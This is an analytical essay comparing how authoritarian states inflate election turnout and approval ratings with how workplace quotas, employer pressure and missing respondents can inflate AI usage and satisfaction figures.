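The Kremlin was content for many Russians to stay home in the 2016 and 2021 parliamentary elections, but in 2026 it tried to raise turnout, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Duma Elections and the Politics of War* (2026). Three days after the polls closed, Putin said the high turnout showed Russians' support for the armed forces fighting in Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Election Turnout Shows Russians Support Military Agenda* (2026)). He was treating voting as support for the war, even though no party on the national ballot openly opposed it.

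Most of what is known about the targets behind this figure comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet based abroad. Its article *Russia’s State Duma election delivered record turnout and a landslide* (2026) reports that Kremlin officials told one deputy governor to aim for turnout of "50%, plus a decent margin" and wanted to pass 50 percent by the second of the three days of voting.

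Regional officials also had targets for the ruling party's vote share. In July the Kremlin cut the target for politically average regions from 50 to 45 percent because United Russia was losing popularity amid petrol shortages, rising prices and fatigue with the war. After Putin joined the campaign, the Kremlin raised that target to 47 percent. In regions where officials already mobilised voters more heavily, it raised the target from 50 percent to 52 or 53. A deputy governor complained in Meduza's *United Russia’s ratings are falling, so why is the Kremlin demanding better* (2026) that targets should rise and fall with a party's popularity, but these were rising as the party's popularity fell. The official expected to have to press people who really didn't want to vote and whom the region had mostly left alone before.

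The pressure then passed down a chain of people who each had something to lose. Governors met mayors, managers of state companies, military officers and heads of loyal civic groups to discuss their "vote buckets", the number of people each could bring to the polls. CEPA's *Russia's Election Campaign Puts Governors on the Hook* (2026), an anonymous article from a Washington think tank, says that supervisors lower down were personally responsible for their staff and could lose benefits or their positions. Instructions also came through ministries, the army and companies, so the same voter might hear them from several sources. The pressure largely did not reach people without a large institution above them, such as the staff of small businesses, housewives, some pensioners and young people who had left education.

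Officials call the workplace part of this "corporate mobilisation". It had existed for years, but personnel departments and deputy head teachers mostly ran it, some of them lazily. For 2026 the Kremlin spread a stricter system across the country. It put mid-level managers and ordinary employees in charge of groups of colleagues, usually several dozen people each. Officials called these overseers "mobilisers" or "brigade leaders". Recruiters preferred sociable, ambitious employees who wanted to please their bosses, and appointed others if nobody suitable came forward. The overseers took courses that included psychology. In some regions, staff also had to bring one to three relatives or friends to the polls.

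In Meduza's *The Kremlin is sending ‘mobilizers’ to psychology classes to help boost turnout* (2026), one deputy governor said closer supervision was needed because an organiser told to bring 100 people would bring them, but at best half, and perhaps only 30, would vote for the government's candidates.

Employers had several ways to check attendance:

- At one state institution in Moscow, names of people who had supposedly not voted began to appear in a group chat that included their managers. The managers demanded to know whether they had voted. An employee told Meduza that some of those named really hadn't.
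- In Khabarovsk, school administrators entered employees' phone numbers in a database called "We Are Together" without their consent. After voting, each employee had to ring a number so that the system could record the call.
- In Tula, employees had to scan a code at the polling station to enter a "quiz".
- In Yakutsk, class teachers had to tell their superiors every two hours which of their pupils' parents had voted.

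In Khabarovsk, a teachers' union organiser said that school staff had not just to vote, but to vote for named candidates and send the head a photograph of the completed ballot. City officials gave these instructions only orally so that they could call them "recommendations" if anyone complained. The accounts from Khabarovsk and Tula come from Na Ravnykh, a legal aid project, and were reported in Meduza's *Russian officials entered public-sector employees’ data into an electronic database* (2026).

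On the first morning of voting, the federal and Moscow online voting systems both had to put people in a virtual queue. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) reports that experts attributed the queues to public employees whose managers had told them to vote and report back by midday. Na Ravnykh counted 74 cases of coercion, and a public map of violations had about 217 reports of coercion and related abuse of office. These show that the practice reached universities, schools and businesses. But they include only cases that somebody dared to report, so they can't be used to estimate what share of Russian workers came under pressure, as a survey like the one from 2011 could.

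Ella Pamfilova, the head of the election commission, announced a turnout of 59.32 percent and called it a record, according to Meduza's *United Russia secures constitutional majority in State Duma with 355 seats* (2026). Turnout was the highest for a parliamentary election since 2011, when it was 60.21 percent. It varied widely by region. The political scientist Alexander Kynev counted 19 regions, including occupied Ukrainian territory, with turnout of at least 70 percent, and 37 with turnout below 50 percent. In Irkutsk it was 36 percent. Either some governors pressed much harder than others or the same pressure worked much better in some places.

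Employers account for only part of the increase. Regional officials told Meduza that the higher targets would also mean more "correction", their word for fraud. Independent forensic estimates put United Russia's real support at roughly 34 to 36 percent.

The officials' accounts do, however, support part of the theory that subordinates deliver too much. One said that regions often exceed the Kremlin's targets to be on the safe side, and that "no one has ever been punished for that". A strategist who works with the Kremlin thought turnout just above 50 percent would have done no harm and caused fewer complaints. The surplus may have started as caution among local officials, but the same strategist said that the Kremlin's political managers had asked the media to draw attention to the record, and that the numbers would be in the president's folder.

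### A quota for AI queries

In March 2025 a Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 employees access to an AI assistant, including salespeople, engineers, technical support staff and administrators. The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of the month only 14.8 percent of the employees had tried it.

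The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the text and time of every query, so they could see how people met the quota as well as how many queries they sent.

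Of the employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries. This is bunching, a pile-up of results at or just above a target. Ordinary work gives people no reason to stop at exactly 200. Only 5 percent sent more than 220, so few people went far beyond the target. The other 95 percent includes people who fell well short of it, so not all of them were clustered near 200.

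The number of queries also rose oddly at the end of the month. Staff sent about 3 percent of the month's queries on a typical day in the first half, but 7 or 8 percent a day on the last few working days, presumably because they were catching up.

Gong and colleagues also classified 31 percent of all queries as repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month. They used a language model to identify personal or off-task queries, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000.

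The real share of wasted queries could be higher. An employee who slightly reworded an old question, or asked a sensible one and ignored the answer, would not have counted as gaming the quota. Some repeated questions are innocent, because people ask again when they want a better answer. But the repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline and became less common when the company lowered the target, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

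### What disappeared when the quota fell

After three months, branches reported that staff found 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to reach. Headquarters lowered the target to 100 in July without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as a new rule while others waited for firmer instructions. Nineteen branches switched that month and eight switched later in the year. The remaining 15 of the 42 branches in the study still enforced the old target in December.

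This confusion was useful to the researchers. In any given month, they could compare employees whose target had fallen with employees of the same company whose target had not. Their method, called difference-in-differences, can be written as

queries = the employee's usual level + the effect of the month + β × (1 if the branch has the lower target, otherwise 0) + chance

The first term accounts for some people always using the assistant more than others. The second accounts for anything that affected the whole company, such as a busy season. β is the average effect of lowering the target, provided that the branches would have followed similar paths without the change. They had followed similar paths before it, and their earlier characteristics did not predict when they switched.

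Employees whose target fell sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a drop of 30 percent relative to the average. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Work-related queries that weren't repeats fell by fewer than three, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change because the margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of six. Within that category, queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's job increased by 11.5 a month.

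People still aimed at the target after it fell, but they paid less attention to it:

| Among employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Sent over 10 percent more than the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

This is much better evidence than anything available about Russian turnout. When the pressure eased, most of the activity that disappeared had already looked pointless. No one has run a similar test in Russia, which would require the Kremlin to relax its demands in half the regions, chosen more or less by accident, to see which voters stay at home.

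Sales also rose by about 7 percent a month after the target fell, based on Gong and colleagues' individual figures for more than 500 salespeople. The staff may have spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant for better things or stopped neglecting customers at the end of the month. The study can't separate these explanations.

The sales result deserves more caution than the result about queries because it comes from only eight branches and its margin of error runs from about 1 percent to 13. Twenty-nine queries a month, fewer than two per working day, also seems too few to explain such a large gain through saved time alone, though the average includes many people who barely used the assistant and so had no time to save. Leaving out any one branch gives a similar estimate, so a single unusual office did not produce the result. The safest conclusion is that the extra queries had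 not been helping sales.

### How well the two cases match

The Chinese company and the Russian campaign work in basically the same way. Somebody at the top sets a target, and managers with power over people's jobs pass it on. Staff then do something a supervisor can count without knowing what they think. In both cases the count rises for reasons that have little to do with enthusiasm. A repeated query counts in full as AI use, much as a spoiled ballot counts toward turnout.

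An employee under the Chinese company's query quota can inflate the usage figure repeatedly, for example by pasting in the same question 50 times. At an honest polling station, a frightened employee can vote only once, so employers who want more ballots have to find more voters.

The two organisations wanted different things, though. The company wanted its staff to do useful work with the assistant, and pointless queries wasted time and computing power. There is no sign that it wanted to impress anyone with the total. It announced the quota and the fine, so managers who saw the monthly count knew what had produced it and could discount it. In Khabarovsk, officials avoided putting their instructions in writing because the voting was supposed to look voluntary. The company lowered its target when staff complained, while the Kremlin raised its targets as the ruling party lost support.

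So the company's figure was distorted in the same way as election figures, but mostly without the same motive. The company had power over the people who produced the figure, but a real parallel also required it to gain from the figure itself, and it didn't. Its experience does show that pressure at work can make an engagement metric misleading without anyone at the top intending it.

Defenders of quotas can reasonably reply that some people need a push to try an unfamiliar tool and are glad of it afterwards. A voter forced to the polls gains nothing comparable, because a vote has no practical use when the outcome is fixed. Before the order, 14.8 percent of staff had tried the assistant. By the end of June, 59.1 percent had, most of them for the first time in April. Among employees whose usage had not been close to the old target, useful queries rose and pointless ones declined after the target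 fell, which suggests that at least some had found a use for the assistant.

This reply is plausible, but the company imposed the quota on every branch at once, so there was no group without a quota for comparison. Some employees would have tried the assistant by June anyway. First use also rose briefly when branches lowered the target, so 200 was apparently higher than needed to get people started. About four in ten employees still had not sent a query three months after the order, despite the threat of a fine.

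Like quotas, leaderboards can press people to use AI. Amazon and Meta each had an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used, and both have since been taken down. A leaderboard has no fixed target, so the telltale cluster at 200 wouldn't appear, and ambitious employees would have a reason to keep going. People in the technology industry already call running up AI use for its own sake "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or pieces of text, by which companies measure and charge for AI.

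Amazon and Meta are in some ways a closer match for the Kremlin than the medical-device maker is, because each has power over its staff and could also gain from their AI use. Both companies build and sell AI products, and heavy use by their own staff could help persuade customers and investors that the products are worth having. An AI company with outside customers usually lacks power over the people who use its tools at work, and their employer usually gains nothing from the AI company's user numbers. But a company that wanted high usage figures for show would have had little reason to take the leaderboard down.

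Even a well-documented case of this sort would concern only engagement metrics. Gong and colleagues did not ask employees whether they liked the assistant, and the company's order did not require a thumbs-up.

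## Does fear inflate approval ratings, and do people who rate AI have anything to fear?

The medical-device company could count its employees' queries, but it could not tell from the count whether anyone liked the assistant. To learn that, a company or a government has to ask, and people may answer differently depending on who they think is listening. In 2024 the Levada Center, Russia's most respected polling agency, asked Russians every month whether they approved of Vladimir Putin's activities. Between 85 and 87 percent said they did, according to IStories (2024), an independent Russian news outlet. People in Russia can be imprisoned for criticising the government, so some respondents may have given the answer that seemed safest.

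### How a disliked government can look secure

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification". In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he uses the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and 16 months later he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, had privately told associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, with Khomeini's permission to stay in France about to run out, his aides were still trying to find him another place of exile.

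In Kuran's model, people weigh two things when they decide what to say in public: how others will reward or punish them, and how much they dislike pretending. Their hopes for a better government don't come into it, because one person's opinion is too small to bring a better government about. Someone who privately opposes the government will therefore claim to support it if

reputation as a supporter − reputation as an opponent > discomfort of pretending

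The left side shrinks as open opposition grows, because opponents can then protect and encourage each other. So each person has a tipping point, the number of open opponents they need to see before they join in.

Imagine ten people who all dislike their government. Two of them would speak out if they saw one other person do it. The other eight need to see two, three, four and so on, up to nine for the last person. Nobody goes first, so a poll finds 100 percent approval. Then the police arrest somebody's brother, and one of the two most willing people speaks out alone. The other joins, which makes two opponents, enough for the person who needed two. The rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken out. If the second person had needed to see two opponents instead of one, nobody would have joined the first, and approval would have settled at 90 percent. A poll taken before the arrest would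 have found 100 percent approval in either group.

This is why Kuran doubts that misery is enough to start a revolt. In one of the paper's worked examples, a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, wants everything the opposition wants, but nobody admits it. If people came to believe that a little over 15 percent openly opposed the government, public support for the government would fall to zero.

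The theory's weakness is that it fits almost any calm country. It is easy to conclude after a revolution that the old regime's support was false all along, but before one, an outsider needs some way to tell whether high approval reflects fear or real support.

### Asking without finding out

The list experiment, which Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi used to ask workers about pressure to vote, also works for approval. Here the longer list adds "I support the leader" to three other statements. If people agree with 1.9 statements on average on the short list and 2.7 on the long one, then

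estimated support = 2.7 − 1.9 = 0.8, or 80 percent

If 90 percent of people say they support the leader when an interviewer asks them directly, the remaining 10 percentage points are an estimate of preference falsification.

One problem with the method is that anyone who agrees with all four statements, or none, reveals their opinion, so researchers try to choose shared statements that few people would accept or reject together. The estimate is also imprecise, because the two groups will differ a little by chance in their views on the other three items. A direct question to 1,600 people might measure support to within two points, while a list experiment of that size can be off by ten. The most serious problem, which researchers studying Putin's popularity ran into, is that people may count differently when the list is longer.

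### Is Putin as popular as the polls suggest?

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran their first list experiments in early 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. They asked half the respondents how many of three politicians they supported, and asked the other half the same question with Putin added to the list. In January the averages were 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him, which implies 81 percent support. When asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. A second list, of Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave an estimate of 79 percent. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and many scholars took the study as evidence that Russians told pollsters the truth.

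Five years later, Putin's rating had dropped to 63 percent and the authorities had become more repressive. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiment several times between November 2020 and June 2022 (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). In the rounds when 63 percent of respondents said they supported Putin, the lists suggested that only 40 to 54 percent did. Taken at face value, this meant that many Russians were hiding their opposition and Putin might no longer have had majority support.

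But the researchers also ran placebo experiments, in which they replaced Putin with someone Russians had no reason to fear discussing. One was Fidel Castro, the former leader of Cuba. Others were Leonid Brezhnev, a Soviet leader who died in 1982, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. If the lists were only uncovering hidden opinions, these men should have done equally well either way. They didn't:

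| Person and date | Say they support him | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

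Hardly anyone in Moscow gets into trouble for disliking Fidel Castro, so fear probably doesn't explain the gap in his ratings. More likely, people miss items when a list gets longer, which makes everyone on it look less popular. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation. It also happened when they replaced the other politicians on the list with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and the gap grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

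Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough estimate of how much of Putin's gap might be due to fear. In June 2022 the difference was 7 points on the lists of names and slightly below zero on the lists of statements. Either figure could easily be off by ten points. Frye and his colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

Survey results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny make it hard to believe that Russians faked support for Castro and Brezhnev out of fear. In March 2021, just after Navalny's arrest, 22 percent of respondents said openly that they supported him, and the list estimate was 23 percent. Frightened people might treat any question about a Soviet leader or ally as a test of loyalty, but it would be strange if they felt obliged to fake enthusiasm for Castro and could still talk freely about Navalny. If Navalny's list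 estimate was also too low, some of his supporters were hiding their support, and he was more popular than he seemed.

Deflation may not affect every politician's estimate equally, though. Careless answers, for instance, pull estimates towards 50 percent. Someone who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, and that difference of one half corresponds to an estimate of 50 percent. Such answers would lower the estimate for a popular politician and raise it for an unpopular one. This could help explain the results for Putin and Navalny, but Grudinin's estimate moved away from 50 percent.

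The fall in Putin's rating is some evidence that respondents answered honestly. Between 2015 and 2020 opposing him became riskier, yet the share of people who told interviewers they supported him fell by more than 20 points. Fear may have kept it from falling further, but it clearly didn't silence everyone. But roughly half of the people approached for these surveys refused to take part, and a list experiment can't reveal anything about them.

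### Fear and conformity in wartime

Supporting a war is different from supporting a president. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) surveyed 3,000 Russians online on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68 percent said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces there, but the list experiment gave an estimate of 53 percent. *Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022), a published version with new data, found that more than 60 percent said they supported the war, but that the true figure was probably about 10 points lower.

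Neither gap is larger than the one Frye and his colleagues found for Castro in 2021, so neither proves much on its own. The variation between people is more informative. In the April survey, support was about the same by either method among people who described themselves as willing to take risks. Among the more cautious half, support was 66 percent when people were asked directly and 46 percent by the list. If miscounting explained this difference, the cautious would have to be much worse at counting than the risk-takers, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

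Chapkovski and Schaub report that 87 percent of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, a far higher share than among everyone else. In the list experiment, their support was about the same as other people's. The researchers think some of these viewers gave what seemed the proper opinion to fit in, not because they feared punishment. Kuran's model covers both motives, since disapproval from neighbours also damages a reputation.

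Some respondents may have no settled opinion to hide. An Atlantic Council analysis of Russian polling describes a conformist group with little interest in politics. Their answers on whether the war should continue follow what they believe the Kremlin intends. If the Kremlin announced peace talks, they would probably favour them. They aren't lying, but an approval rating that includes them overstates how many people have made up their minds.

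The online sample was younger, more urban and better educated than Russia as a whole, and the platform paid people to take part, which may have encouraged them to click through quickly. Adjusting the April results for age, sex and education raised support on both measures and narrowed the gap from 15 points to 10. Online lists also may not err in the same direction as lists in face-to-face interviews. Frye and his colleagues mention an online experiment in which a similar list made Putin look more popular than he was.

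### Why the Chinese results disagree

In polls, more than 90 percent of Chinese citizens usually say they trust or support their national government. The political scientist Wenfang Tang tested these answers with a list experiment in the 2012–13 World Values Survey, a nationally representative survey conducted face to face. The experiment raised measured distrust by only 4 percentage points, according to *Making the list* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022).

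Later experiments found much more concealment. *Support for government in China*, a newsletter article by Hickel, compares several of them. The estimates of support or trust were 62 percent in a 2018 study, 66 percent in a 2019 study, and 77 percent for the central government in Nicholson and Huang's study. The most recent, from 2024, put support for President Xi Jinping at 65 to 70 percent.

That last study used two online surveys from 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to resemble the census population. When the first survey asked directly, 94 percent said they supported Xi. The researchers think Tang's method gave people too little privacy. Some of the shared statements were about things an official could check, such as going to a sports match every week, and interviewers elsewhere have watched respondents count the items on their fingers.

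This is a fair criticism of the face-to-face survey, but the newer survey has the problem that Frye and his colleagues discovered. It also used lists of statements, which in Russia lowered measured support for Castro by 31 points. The drop of 25 to 30 points for Xi could in principle have the same cause.

The better evidence comes from a different question in the same survey. When people who said they would not protest against the government were asked why, only 8 percent cited fear. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. People missing items on longer lists can't explain the higher figure, because that should have lowered it. Random clicking could explain both this rise and the fall in Xi's support, since both figures moved towards 50 percent. But roughly six in ten respondents would have had to click at random to lower Xi's support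 that far, and the researchers had already excluded the fastest and slowest tenth. Many Chinese citizens are therefore probably hiding their views, although the exact share is very uncertain.

### Does looking popular make a ruler popular?

People who hear that everyone else supports the president may come to sincerely support him too, perhaps because they assume the others know something or because they like to agree with the people around them. In *Endogenous Popularity* (2023), Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues tested this in four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021. Putin's approval was then only a little above 60 percent, still a majority but far below its earlier peak, so the researchers could truthfully present the same number as good or bad news.

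Some respondents heard that about two-thirds of Russians supported Putin and that this majority was strong and stable. Others heard that only about two-thirds did and that this was fewer than in recent years. A third group heard neither statement. All three groups then said whether they supported him.

The bad news lowered support by 6 to 11 percentage points in every survey, while the good news had no detectable effect in any of them. In the 2026 experiment on turnout, by contrast, a high figure did reassure supporters of the ruling party, but not other people.

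The people who heard the bad news might have felt freer to admit what they already thought. The researchers tested this by following the message with a list experiment in their largest survey, which had more than 14,000 usable responses. Support fell by 12 points on the list, about as much as on the direct question. If the news had only made people more willing to admit their views, the list estimate should not have changed, because the list already let them answer in private. Artificial deflation doesn't undermine this comparison, because it would have lowered the estimate for every group, and the researchers were interested only in the difference between groups.

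It is less clear why good news had no effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that either people already thought Putin was popular and learned nothing new, or people pay more attention to bad news. The second explanation seems to fit better, because they also cite a December 2021 survey in which only about 42 percent of Russians believed that most citizens supported him, so many people could have been surprised by good news.

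*How popular is Putin really*, a summary for general readers in Good Authority, says that much of Putin's support rests on the perception that he is popular. This slightly overstates the experiment's findings, since most of his supporters still supported him after hearing bad news about his ratings. But a loss of 6 to 11 points from one sentence in a survey is large, and it gives a ruler good reason to keep falling ratings out of the news. It also makes Kuran's bandwagon more dangerous to the ruler, because some people would stop pretending to support him while others really changed their minds.

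### What does a thumbs-down cost?

People can be guarded about their opinions even where the state doesn't punish critics. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) reports on a poll by the think tank Populace and the polling firm YouGov in which 61 percent of Americans admitted keeping their true opinions on sensitive topics to themselves. Keeping quiet is milder than lying, but it happens in a country where criticising the president is legal and common. AI ratings could likewise be distorted without any threat from the state if they reached a boss, a colleague or anyone else whose opinion the user cares about.

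For most people who use a chatbot at home, a rating reaches nobody who would punish them for it. In Kuran's terms, their reputation is the same whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so any discomfort at pretending is reason enough to be honest. The company may well link the click to an account, but it has no motive to punish a customer for complaining, and it would lose useful information if customers feared punishment. On Chatbot Arena, visitors don't know which company's model they are judging until they have voted.

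Because the names are hidden, visitors also can't favour a model for being popular, which is most of what Buckley and her colleagues would look for in an AI ranking. Ordinary thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings offer less protection, because the user knows the product's name and may have read that hundreds of millions of people use it. Whether that makes anyone like an answer more is an open question, but the Russian experiment gives little reason to expect it, since good news about Putin's popularity didn't help him.

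The problem of fear does not carry over to ordinary consumer ratings of AI, because the company has no power over the people who give them. A chatbot that a repressive state ran or monitored could be an exception, since a thumbs-down for an answer about the president might look like disapproval of the president.

### Praising the tool in front of the boss

A manager does have that power. Suppose a department head has persuaded the board to buy an AI assistant and asks at a meeting whether it has helped. An employee who says no may sound slow, stubborn or easy to replace. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. This is the closest match in AI to the Russian who tells an interviewer that the president is doing well.

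Other surveys concern how workers describe their own use of AI. One from October 2026, which the analytics company Visier helped to produce, asked 1,000 full-time American employees about AI at work. According to PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket*, a Hungarian news report, 48 percent exaggerated how much they used AI or how good they were at it to meet their bosses' expectations. In *Faking it*, McEachran (2026) attributes exaggerated claims of skill to fear of losing one's job. But workers can overstate their own skill without praising the tool.

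The surveys don't all agree. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe, which found in August that employees had largely stopped faking expertise in AI. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that they had become overconfident instead. Both surveys come from companies that sell software to employers, and both rely on people to admit dishonesty, which they may not do.

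Some employees instead have a reason to hide that they use AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors were told whether an employee had used AI, then decided whether to trust the employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68 percent of employees who hadn't used AI and 24 percent of those who had. Supervisors trusted AI users less even in workplaces that encouraged AI. An employee might therefore praise the assistant in a staff survey but not admit to using it for a report. Few Russians have a similar reason to hide support for Putin, since praising him to a pollster is unlikely to hurt their chances of promotion.

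Overstated benefits at work could still meet all three parts of the test. The manager has power over the staff, gains from good news if the board is expecting results, and receives answers that are more favorable than the truth. Nobody has established how exaggerated those answers are, or how often managers benefit from the inflated figure rather than just being misled by it. Overstated answers are also more likely to appear in a report on whether the software was worth the money than in the ratings that train the model. Employees would exaggerate in those ratings only if they thought their manager could see what they clicked.

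An employer who wanted to know what staff really think of an AI assistant could borrow the pollsters' method. The longer list would add "The AI assistant saves me time" to a few dull statements about the office. The survey could also include a placebo, perhaps a statement about the new coffee machine, to check whether longer lists lower the estimates regardless of topic. Only a big employer could do this, because even 1,600 respondents leave a margin of error of about ten points. A smaller firm would do better to have an outsider run an anonymous survey and compare the answers with what people say at meetings.

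### Ratings that can hurt somebody

Ratings on online marketplaces become inflated even when no boss is involved. A driver who gets one star from a passenger may lose work, and on sites where both sides leave ratings, the driver can give the passenger a low rating in return. The economists Filippas, Horton and Golden attribute the rise in ratings on such sites partly to customers' reluctance to harm the people they rate. Once nearly everyone gets five stars, four stars looks like a complaint, so the next customer feels even more pressure to give five.

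Marketplace ratings are a good example of ratings that misrepresent what people think, but they are a poor model for chatbot ratings because a chatbot can't lose its livelihood or give the user a bad review. The same pressure could return when the rating affects a person who uses the AI for work, such as a freelancer who sells AI-generated illustrations or a support agent whose replies a chatbot drafts. A customer who disliked the drafted replies might still give five stars to spare the agent, more out of kindness than fear, and the software company could then quote the inflated score.

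Some people are also polite to chatbots themselves, and may go easy on one that asks how it did. This is the weakest of the three parallels with authoritarian approval, because a polite user can click thumbs-down without consequences. Good manners would also presumably benefit every chatbot about equally, so they would do little to change which one ranked highest. Politeness could matter more if a company made its chatbot seem hurt by criticism. The company would then be causing the distortion and gaining from it, but unlike Russian governors, it would be exploiting sympathy.

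## How do regimes change who counts, and who is missing from AI scores?

A staff survey about an AI assistant includes the employee who praises it to please the boss, but not the colleague who quit last month because of it. Governments can use similar absences to improve their election figures without frightening or persuading anybody. They can shorten the list of eligible voters, choose where voting takes place, or limit who is on the ballot.

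When people are missing from an authoritarian election, officials have usually arranged their absence or at least find it convenient. People are often missing from AI approval scores without anyone intending it, but those scores can be just as misleading.

### Soviet voters who left the roll

Soviet ballots had one candidate per seat, and officials routinely announced turnout above 99 percent. Anyone who expected to be away on election day could collect a certificate that was valid at any polling station in the country, and officials then took that person's name off the roll at home. People used the certificates as a fairly safe way to avoid voting altogether. *The functions of elections in the USSR* (Zaslavsky and Brym, 1978) brought this practice to wider attention.

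Suppose a district has 1,000 adults. Fifty collect certificates and never use them, and 948 of the remaining 950 vote. Officials can leave out the fifty and report turnout of 99.8 percent, although only 94.8 percent of the adults voted.

This suited both sides. The citizen skipped a pointless vote without openly refusing, and local officials kept their near-perfect figure. *Soviet Elections Revisited* (Karklins, 1986) describes vote evasion as covert and informally tolerated. In its large sample of recent emigrants, non-voters tended to be more interested in politics than voters, more critical in outlook and more likely to have engaged in dissident behaviour. Non-voting was concentrated in Moscow and Leningrad and associated with the generation that grew up after Stalin. Emigrants probably disliked the system more than most people, so the sample can't show how common evasion was nationwide.

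Northmore-Ball and Tertytchnaya (2023), in *The long-term effects of voting for autocracy*, combined surveys of more than 40,000 Russians from 1991 to 2018. People who had first voted between 1946 and 1966, when the Communist Party worked especially hard to get everyone to the polls, kept the habit and were still more likely to vote than other generations. A government that inherits such voters doesn't need to do as much to mobilise them.

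### Polling stations that always report 100 percent

Russia calculates turnout from the number of ballots officials give out, which is almost the same as the number cast. Temporary stations, such as those at airports and railway stations, have no register in advance. Officials there report the register as equal to the number of ballots they gave out, so turnout is always 100 percent. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) puts such special cases at 3 to 5 percent of all stations in federal elections between 2000 and 2012, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 stations.

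The rule doesn't necessarily inflate national turnout. Suppose 500 of a town's 1,000 registered voters take part, 20 of them at the railway station. If officials remove those 20 from their home register, turnout is still 500 out of 1,000. If they forget, the 20 are listed twice, the combined register grows to 1,020 names, and turnout falls to 49 percent.

But the rule makes false ballots easier to hide. Someone who adds ballots at an ordinary station will eventually run out of registered people who stayed home. At a temporary station, every false ballot adds a false voter to the register. Twenty false ballots would raise the town's turnout from 50 to 51 percent, while the station would still report its usual 100 percent. This weakness doesn't prove that anyone has exploited the rule.

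### Where voting takes place

In September 2026, Russia held a parliamentary election for the first time in the four Ukrainian regions it had declared annexed in 2022. Martial law was in force there, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre. Russian authorities said the four regions had more than 3.5 million voters. Voting began there at the end of August, weeks earlier than in most of Russia.

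ABC News' *Russian holds parliamentary vote in areas it seized from Ukraine* (2026) reports that an armed soldier stood nearby as people cast their ballots at one polling station in the Donetsk region. In the same article, Violeta Artemchuk, who coordinates the human rights group Donbas SOS, said that troops and security agents escorted election officials from house to house. She also said that the authorities threatened to fire public employees and made pensions and other payments conditional on voting.

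On 18 September, the first day of voting in most of Russia, officials in occupied Donetsk reported that turnout had already reached 75 percent, or more than a million people. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma elections begin with record online turnout* (2026) found this implausible even for an election held at gunpoint. The ruling party won all 11 seats in the occupied territories, according to Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода, *11 крісел з 11*).

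The occupying authorities supply both the number of ballots and the number of voters, and nobody independent can check either. But these four regions can't explain much of Russia's national turnout. Even if 75 percent had voted in all four, adding 3.5 million people to a national roll of roughly 110 million would raise turnout by about half a percentage point. The local turnout figure is more useful to Moscow as apparent consent to the annexation. Putin stressed that residents were voting for the parliament for the first time "since their reunification with Russia". Nine Ukrainian human rights groups said Russia was using the vote to legitimise the occupation.

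Myanmar's military rulers got a similar benefit by leaving territory out. They held an election in three rounds between December 2025 and January 2026, but only in 265 of the country's 330 townships, because fighting or armed opponents made voting impossible in the others. Officials announced that about 52 percent of eligible voters in the participating townships voted in the first round, so people living under the military's opponents didn't count as non-voters. If the missing townships held a fifth of all eligible voters, 52 percent turnout in the rest would be about 42 percent of the whole electorate.

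The generals presumably wanted to control those townships, so this exclusion was partly forced on them. But they chose to hold the election anyway, and they had already dissolved the party that won the previous one.

### Taking a party off the ballot

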